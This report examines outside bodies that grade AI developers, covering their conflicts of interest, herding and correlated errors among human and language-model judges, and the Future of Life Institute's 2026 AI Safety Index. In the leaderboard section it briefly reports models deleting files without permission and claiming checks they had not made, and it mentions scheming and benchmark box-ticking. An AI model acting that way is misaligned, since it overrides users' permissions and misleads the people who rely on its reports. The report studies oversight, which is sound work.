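# When a few outside bodies grade AI developers: herding, box-ticking and conflicts of interest

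## Who grades AI developers, who pays them and who relies on them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangerous abilities. They publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. These companies also want to sell their models, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion. Several kinds of organisation now offer one, as a letter grade, a ranking, a test report or an audit opinion. In this report, a grader is any outside body that judges an AI developer or its models for others to rely on. There are few graders, and most people who use their results could not repeat the work, so a grader's mistake tends to mislead everyone who trusted it.

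### Four kinds of grader

Scorecard publishers compare companies' safety practices in a table of grades. Examples of scorecards include the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such publishers have made only limited efforts to add non-public information to what companies disclose. They can therefore see whether a company has a written policy, but they know much less about whether staff follow it. Journalists, investors and others use scorecards to compare companies quickly.

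Leaderboard companies rank models by how they perform for users or on tests. Arena, formerly LMArena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which is better. It has data on a great deal of ordinary use but none on a developer's internal workings. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in its agent mode, where models carry out work in several steps. For most of its history, the ranking has measured what people like, not safety. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares how well 27 models kept to their users' intentions across 90,000 sessions. It reported that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. Developers consult Arena's rankings before releases, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and corporate buyers use them to decide which model to trust.

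Evaluators test what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, often before release. Some are non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research (which concentrates on deception) and SecureBio (biological risks). Others are government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most evaluators get black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read the answers. A few have also seen a model's written reasoning, or tried a version with its safeguards removed. The public often gets a short passage in the developer's system card, and some system cards do not name the evaluator. Developers are the first to use the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the UK and US bodies found problems that developers then fixed before launch.

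Auditors check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. They may read internal records and interview staff as well as test the model. Such audits are well established for ordinary computer security, and some AI developers buy the same certificates as other software firms. AI safety auditing has barely begun. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. (METR is both an evaluator and, occasionally, an auditor.) They propose that the board and sometimes a regulator should receive the full audit report, and that the public should receive a summary.

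The people who wrote the paper have an interest of their own. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He founded the non-profit on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Kahn (2026) put it in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Several of the 48 authors work for evaluators, so they know the field from the inside and would like it to grow.

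Relying on a grade means using it instead of making one's own assessment. A bank relies on Arena if it picks a model because it ranks high on Arena's leaderboard, without testing it on the bank's own work. This is often sensible. Brundage and colleagues say one of the main benefits of auditing is that buyers without much technical skill could share one assessment instead of each needing their own. But buyers save this effort by not checking for themselves, so they are unlikely to catch an error.

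### Who pays

A grader has a conflict of interest when its own success depends on the party it judges, most plainly when that party pays it. Arena sells detailed performance analytics to model developers and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. The service started in September 2025 and reached $30 million in annualised revenue by December; by June 2026 that figure had more than tripled, according to The Next Web (2026). A ranking that angered a large developer could therefore cost Arena money, though this does not show that Arena has tilted any ranking.

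Auditors in this model are tempted to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues think contracts should forbid payment based on the audit's result, but they point out that an auditor may still believe the next contract depends on a friendly finding. They draw this warning from financial auditing. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both at risk.

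Some evaluators set rules to limit the danger. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that does paid testing, charges for-profit developers market rates where practical and caps revenue from them at 10% of its total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. It keeps the right to publish non-confidential insights and has turned down contracts that would restrict that right. Even with the cap, FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models.

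Under a second arrangement, the readers of a grade pay for it, whether they are corporate customers, investors or insurers. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But a grade is hard to sell if anyone can read it for free, so a grader funded by readers has a reason to keep its results behind a paywall, where outsiders cannot check them. It may also favour the conclusions its subscribers want. The evidence on alternative payment models is thin, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one.

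Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. A grader funded by grants has no customer to please, but it may drift towards the subjects that worry its donors or find it awkward to report that a risk looks small. Philanthropic graders can also have ties to the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it has also taken funds from Google and a British government department, and it made a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classes a grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, but a provider's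 credits as only partly so, because the provider can take them back.

Governments are the fourth payer. The UK institute reports annual funding of £66 million, so it does not depend on clients or donors. A government grader has reason to test what ministers worry about, and perhaps to be lenient with an industry the government wants to attract. Brundage and colleagues observe that national institutes often specialise in risks that match national priorities. They suggest that several governments appoint the board of a future body overseeing AI auditors, so that no single government can capture it.

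Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. Before a model is released, only its developer can provide it for testing. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." Even an evaluator that has never taken money from a developer can be in this position. MINT Research reported that Brundage has floated a rule for audits under which "auditees can pay but not select". This would stop developers from choosing their auditors, but continued access would need a separate guarantee.

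### A few hundred people

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employed "only a few hundred" full-time staff on frontier AI safety evaluation. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff. The count is rough and leaves out leaderboard companies and conventional security auditors. No newer total seems to exist. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, which describes a research training programme, still lists a regular report on auditing organisations only as a sample project for trainees. The AI Evaluator Forum, which private evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards, began with eight members, all in the United States or Britain.

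The field is small partly because few people can do the work, and the developers employ many of them. Experts who leave often keep shares in their old company. Financial auditing rules would normally disqualify them, but Brundage and colleagues fear that a strict ban would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, but let other team members hold it if they disclose it. Governments also struggle to match private salaries.

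Access is another limit, because a new evaluator can test unreleased models only if a developer lets it. Testers with access told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks, and that several organisations often had to share one connection with a cap on use. In most places, no company has to offer even that much. Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits, but only from 2028.

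Developers and evaluators also both have something to keep secret. A developer will not hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. If an evaluator sends its test questions to the developer's servers, the developer can see them and train on them. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way to protect both the weights and the questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions from an unused reserve held by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed portion of a computer whose contents neither side could read, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the weights.

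MINT Research described gaps in the trial. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed the certificate confirming what had run. The computing added less than 5% in overhead, but the main expense was legal agreements and code review, which small organisations are least able to afford. The method solves part of the confidentiality problem, but AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so the public still has no grade to rely on.

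### Few graders, or graders who err together

Concentration means that a field has few graders, and correlation means that its graders tend to make the same mistakes. A field can easily have one without the other. Suppose twenty scorecard publishers all work from the same system cards. If one card overstates a safeguard, all twenty may give the company too high a mark, and adding another publisher that uses the same cards would not fix this. Now suppose there are only two graders, one testing the model with private questions and the other reading the company's internal records. This field is as concentrated as it could be without a monopoly, yet an error by one grader is little evidence that the other has erred.

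Graders herd when they reach the same judgement by following one another or sharing inputs rather than independently, which can lead them to make the same errors. One input they might share is an AI model that scores other models' answers. Arena found that such judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. If several graders used the same model as judge, they would probably all favour that model, and readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

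Box-ticking means that a developer meets the letter of a criterion without achieving the safety that the criterion was supposed to indicate. Because the developer does it, it can mislead any number of graders at once. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A model trained on a security test could pass it without being secure.

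There is also a case for having few graders. Evaluators use different threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how) and different scoring rules, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that this makes comparing their results difficult or meaningless. A single grader that applies one method to every company avoids this problem. A grader that works with several developers also learns from each. For example, Apollo Research argues that few people know how to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and that an outside specialist can pool that knowledge across companies.

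The need for secrecy is another reason to have few graders. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require his team to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Every additional grader that holds these details is another place they could leak from. The answer keys to some biological tests carry the same risk.

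Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want a broad pool of auditors, partly so that the whole system doesn't fail if one auditor does. UK AISI, the British institute, argues that the science of evaluation gets richer as more parties attempt it. On comparability, their position seems stronger than the case for having only a few graders, because many graders can share a method. UK AISI (2026) reported that the international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, and the AI Evaluator Forum has issued its own standard. But a flaw in a shared method affects everyone who adopts it, so grading could become less concentrated while graders' errors become more correlated. The secrecy argument is harder to answer where the test material is itself dangerous, but it doesn't apply to scorecards, since most of them grade documents that anyone can download.

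## How separate judges come to share the same error

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. They may have read the same documents, followed whoever published first, stayed near the consensus to protect themselves, or run the same test. How much this matters depends on how similar their errors tend to be, which statisticians measure with a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 when knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the judges always err alike.

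### Common evidence

Suppose several judges each score developers' safeguards out of 100 and someone publishes the average. The judges' independent mistakes raise some scores and lower others, so averaging cancels many of them. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges took from the same system card.

Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error, a measure of how widely the errors spread over many companies, and suppose that every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ. The error in the average of n judges then has the variance

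σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. For independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Asking how many independent judges would match the correlated group gives the effective number of judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If system cards account for 60% of the variance in each judge's error (an invented figure) and the rest is independent, the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.6. Seven judges, the size of the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, would then count as about 1.5 independent judges. A hundred would still count as less than 1.7, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would make the seven count as 3.2, so giving them some different evidence would help far more than recruiting another 93 judges.

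The formula covers only errors that vary from company to company. If all the judges are too lenient with every company, the average is too lenient by the same amount, and the effective number does not reflect this.

### Following earlier verdicts

Judges with different evidence can still share one judge's error if they see each other's verdicts. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons well. An information cascade begins when a judge's best choice is to follow the earlier verdicts, whatever their own evidence suggests.

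The basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues applies easily to grading. Judges decide in turn whether a company's safeguards are sound, and at the outset sound and unsound are equally likely. Each judge has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and tosses a coin if the two answers seem equally likely.

The first judge follows their own evidence. The second judge repeats the first verdict if their own evidence agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second judge flips a coin. Both judges have correct evidence 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). In another 10.5% of cases, only the first has correct evidence, but the coin gives the second the right answer (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5). Both verdicts are therefore correct 59.5% of the time. By the same calculation, both are wrong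 19.5% of the time (9% plus 10.5%), and the judges split in the remaining 21% of cases.

Suppose the first two verdicts are "sound" but the third judge's own evidence points to "unsound". The third judge should still choose "sound". The first verdict cancels out the third judge's evidence, and the second more likely came from favourable evidence than from a coin toss, so the chance that the safeguards are sound is still about 57%. The fourth judge knows that the third would have chosen "sound" either way, and so learns nothing from the third verdict. Every later judge is in the same position, so a hundred matching verdicts can rest on the evidence of two judges, or on the evidence of one judge and a coin toss.

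When the first two judges split, the third decides as if no one had gone before, and fewer than 1% of sequences are still undecided after six judges. About 75% of sequences eventually settle on the right answer and 25% on the wrong one. A single judge alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so judging in sequence is only slightly more accurate. Seven judges who decided separately and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 13% of the time.

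Because a cascade contains so little evidence, it is also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public finding can break it, even one slightly weaker than each judge's private evidence. In their example, a thousand people decide in turn, each with private evidence that is right 75% of the time. Without public findings, 81% of sequences end correctly. An average of one finding per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Judges could also publish their evidence with their verdicts, so that contrary evidence would add up and eventually overturn a mistaken consensus.

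The order in which judges report matters too. If the best-informed judge goes first, everyone else copies, and the group is no more accurate than that one judge. It may be better for the least accurate judge to go first, although Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to see how that order would arise on its own. In AI grading, better-informed judges tend to go first, because evaluators who test a model before release know more than people working from public documents and also report earlier.

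Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. Anderson and Holt (1997) had subjects take turns privately drawing a ball from one of two urns and announcing which urn they thought it was. Two-thirds of the balls in each urn matched the urn's colour, so a draw was informative but could mislead. Subjects often followed earlier announcements against the evidence of their own draw, and Anderson and Holt reported a close fit with the theory. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, then tested whether subjects reasoned as the theory assumes and found little support for it. A simple rule of following one's own evidence explained the choices much better. People who rely heavily on their own evidence start fewer cascades, so a run of matching verdicts may contain more information than the theory implies. But incentives can encourage cascades. Hung and Plott (2001),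 in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded conforming, and observed substantial cascades.

### Being wrong in company

A judge in a cascade thinks the consensus is probably right, but other judges hide their doubts about it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information because they want to look able. The model assumes that able managers see parts of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in a lecture, *Reputational Herding*. Onlookers who cannot tell the two apart therefore take matching decisions as a sign of ability. They also know that nobody can foresee everything, so they blame a manager less for failing with the others than for failing alone.

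In a reply to Scharfstein and Stein, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that, outside degenerate cases, this kind of herding can arise in Scharfstein and Stein's model even if able managers' information is uncorrelated. Scharfstein and Stein had thought the correlation was necessary. An evaluator could face the same temptation if it alone found a dangerous ability in an AI model that others had passed. It might lose future work if it published a false alarm, whereas missing a danger that everyone else missed would be easier to excuse.

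*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found evidence of this pressure among stock analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate earnings forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, even when accuracy was held constant. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus and were less likely to forecast promptly. The job losses are the stronger evidence. Beginners might stay close to the consensus because they know less and sensibly defer to others, but that would not explain why they were more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts that were no less accurate.

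*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tests a related model by comparing award-winning analysts with runners-up of similar ability. The model predicts that experts with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake. It also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. If that holds for AI graders, reading the same system cards gives them the same errors and also makes them less willing to depart from one another. Most AI evaluators are young organisations, so they may be more like the inexperienced analysts than the award winners.

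### One method, many users

Graders can also share an error because they use the same test, much as investors do when they follow the same adviser's voting advice. A shared test can make the group less accurate even if it is better than what each grader would otherwise have used. Suppose that seven independent graders are each right 70% of the time, and that a shared test is right 80% of the time. Adopting the test makes each grader more accurate, but when it is wrong, all seven are wrong. The group then errs 20% of the time, compared with 13% for a majority vote of the independent graders. The test would have to be right more than 87% of the time to improve on that vote.

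Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though both would do better if they both used their own evaluators. This happens because, with a shared ranking, the firm that goes second may have to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would give a fresh opinion of everyone left.

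The theorem doesn't imply that every shared tool is harmful, because a sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture in such a market seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. This is less reassuring for grading, because two graders with the same test will pass the same unsafe model, unlike firms that share a list but still hire different people.

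### When language models do the grading

Evaluators often use one AI model to score another's answers. Arena found that such judges favour their own answers, which is a reason to use several. But a panel of models from different companies may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

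Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The researchers also used one model's answers to mark the others. This gave too much credit to models weaker than the marker, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct, and too little to stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the marker had got wrong.

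Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of votes in a panel of nine models from seven developers. The main test was 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best single member at 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

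In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked panels to pick the better answer in each pair. They compared frontier models with smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 10 judges: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
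| 3 frontier models from three developers | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 11 judges: six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

The three frontier models in the table were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models brought in more independent information, but the majority vote of the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

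Human judges also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between four and six independent ones on the same kind of question, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. These experiments all use questions with an accepted answer, and the correlations might be higher or lower for judgements about safety. An evaluator that scores its tests with a panel of models would have to measure how correlated the models' errors are on its own material.

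### Telling shared error from honest agreement

Good graders also agree with each other. Seven independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will all be right in about 70% of cases. If every grader gives a company a low mark, the reason may be that its failings are obvious. Disagreement doesn't show that graders are good, either. ESG raters, who score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, often disagree, and if they are measuring the same thing, some of them must be wrong.

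Comparing errors is therefore more useful than comparing grades, which is why Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models got wrong. But judges may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this explanation by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. The shuffling preserved each model's error rate and the difficulty of the questions, but removed any other link between the models. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached the observed 0.39.

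Some questions might still be hard for models and easy for people, so Hossain and colleagues used open-weight models to measure difficulty instead. After this adjustment, the correlation among frontier models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty, at least as measured by weaker models, explains little of the shared error.

Safety grades can rarely be checked against a known correct answer, so graders need other tests. The easiest is to have each grader seal a grade, with reasons and a level of confidence, before seeing anyone else's. If the sealed grades are scattered and the final ones are close together, the graders influenced one another. They may have become more accurate, and their reasons help to show whether they did. A grader who changes a grade after reading a new document has learned something, but may only be following the others if the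 change comes after hearing their grades. Recording confidence is useful because two people can give the same grade with very different degrees of doubt. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, collected subjects' beliefs for this reason, to distinguish people who ignored their own evidence from people who merely acted alike.

Sealing grades stops graders from copying each other, but a nervous grader can still guess the consensus, and grades based on the same system card still share its errors. To detect those errors, an organiser could randomly pick half of a panel to see only public documents and give the other half test results and staff interviews. If the two halves reach the same grade, the system card is probably not what made them agree. If they differ, the organiser would then need to find out which evidence was misleading.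 Running two different tests of the same ability checks for errors in methods in the same way.

Later outcomes are the most direct check on whether an agreed grade was right. One failure at a company that every grader approved could be bad luck, but a run of such failures would be strong evidence of shared error. Serious failures are rare and most graders have short records, so estimating the correlation between their errors this way would take years. For panels of models, Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Human graders could be tested in a similar way, by giving them a case file with a known flaw and counting how many miss it.

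## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Since late 2024 it has also graded AI companies. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) gives nine companies letter grades for their safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts set the grades, but they all work from the same file of evidence, so a mistake in the file can mislead the whole panel.

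### From evidence to letter grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators. An indicator can be a practice, such as paying outsiders who find flaws in a model, or a result, such as a score on a safety benchmark. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities.
- Current harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
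- Safety frameworks (4) covers the policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation.

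Most of the evidence comes from public system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and how they use new models internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The reviewers then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each grade has a written standard, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to trials with human volunteers. The institute converts the letters to numbers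 (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, and about a third of a point for a plus or minus), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a reviewer can mark a company harshly, or depart from the rest of the panel, without having to defend the grade in public. But outsiders cannot calculate how much the reviewers disagreed or how correlated their judgements were. Publishing the spread of grades without names would solve most of this problem.

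### The summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
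| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI ranked first for its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. No company had run a trial with human volunteers to see whether the flagship model under review made dangerous tasks easier, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

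Broken promises troubled the reviewers most. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Under the third version of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic promises a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that the risk depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges too.

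### Small differences and large headlines

Letter grades make some small differences in score look important. The published scores fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter whose value it has reached. A B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic missed one by 0.04. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 six months later, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The summer scorecard therefore lowers its grade from a C+ to a C, although the results text in the same document still gives it a C+.

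If four reviewers graded each domain, raising one reviewer's grade by a single step, from C to C+, would raise the company's overall score by 0.0125. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+, and four would have given Anthropic a B-. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much too large for such changes to reverse their order, but the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, is not meaningful because a single change could reverse it.

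The choice of domains matters more. Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is higher because it uses the reviewers' averages before rounding. Without existential safety, the average is 2.8, a B-. The finding that no company scored above a C+ therefore depends on giving existential safety a sixth of the total.

Dropping that domain does not change the order at the top. OpenAI would score 2.26 and Google DeepMind 2.14. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing, and a buyer who cared only about how thoroughly a company tests its models would put OpenAI first.

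The institute includes existential safety because leading governance frameworks do not address it explicitly and several of the graded companies expect to build human-level AI within a few years. People who think such systems are far off, or that present harms deserve more attention, would give the domain less weight. Adding reviewers cannot settle this disagreement, because every reviewer grades the same six domains. The domain grades are more useful than the overall letter grade, since readers can apply their own weights to them.

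The standards for each grade have also changed. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a safety framework earned an A if it "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks", and a C if it offered moderate confidence of preventing them. By summer 2026, an A required a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and oversight, and a C meant a basic framework without clear thresholds. Reviewers previously had to judge whether a framework would work, which is very hard. They now mainly check what the document contains, which they can do more consistently, but developers can also satisfy the new standard more easily by box-ticking.

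Over that year, the framework grades rose from C to B- for Anthropic, from C to C+ for OpenAI, from D+ to C for Google DeepMind and from D+ to C- for Meta. These are the four companies that the panel criticised for weakening their pledges. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published new or fuller frameworks in the meantime, which may have earned them the better grades. OpenAI was graded on the same April 2025 framework both times. Its rise could be due to the new standard or to the change in reviewers, since three of the seven in 2026 had not taken part a year earlier.

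### Borrowed evidence

The institute relies on other organisations for some of its information. SaferAI, a research non-profit that rates safety frameworks, provided the indicators for that domain and shared the evidence behind its own ratings. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that also scores AI companies, provided a list of their technical safety research. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helped assess whistleblowing policies. Many of the benchmark results come from Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

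This borrowing saves work and often improves the evidence, since SaferAI knows more about safety frameworks than most people the institute could hire. But borrowed material can be out of date or incomplete. AI Lab Watch last updated its site in September 2025, for example, so the institute's staff had to add later research and research by companies Stein-Perlman did not cover.

The institute chose which companies to grade partly by their rankings on Arena's leaderboard on 11 April 2026. It also considered evidence of continued investment and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. One of the main findings is that Europe leads on AI regulation while its top AI company, Mistral, came last on safety. A single company's result is little evidence of whether European rules make companies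 safer.

### How independent is SaferAI's agreement?

SaferAI's own ratings cover twelve companies and assess only their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

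Five companies have published frameworks that both organisations graded:

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those are at least this close to a given order, so the match is unlikely to be luck. The companies may really differ in the way both organisations found, or the organisations may agree because they used the same indicators and much of the same evidence.

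The connection was closer in summer 2025, when the institute imported SaferAI's assessment directly and reviewers saw SaferAI's percentages before choosing their letter grades. On risk governance, for example, their sheet listed Anthropic at 48% and Meta at 15%. Reviewers could hardly have avoided being influenced by these scores. In 2026 the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left all the scoring to its own panel. This removes the most direct way for reviewers to copy SaferAI's scores, though both organisations still start from the same idea of what a good framework contains.

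Some of the agreement does seem real. The risk assessment domain does not use SaferAI's indicators, yet it also puts Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, Meta in the middle and xAI below. The two organisations also graded different versions of some documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and the institute's panel read the April 2026 version. Even so, nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies' own publications, which might make the same companies look better than they are in both rankings.

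The disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues preferred Meta's framework because it described possible threats and later monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. They thought other scorecards ranked Google DeepMind higher because they also count research and system cards. That could explain its higher rank in the overall index, but not in the safety frameworks domain, where the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and still placed it ahead. Newer versions of the frameworks may have changed the order, or Google DeepMind's stronger research record may have influenced the reviewers. SaferAI's gap was only one percentage point, so a small effect of either kind could have reversed the order.

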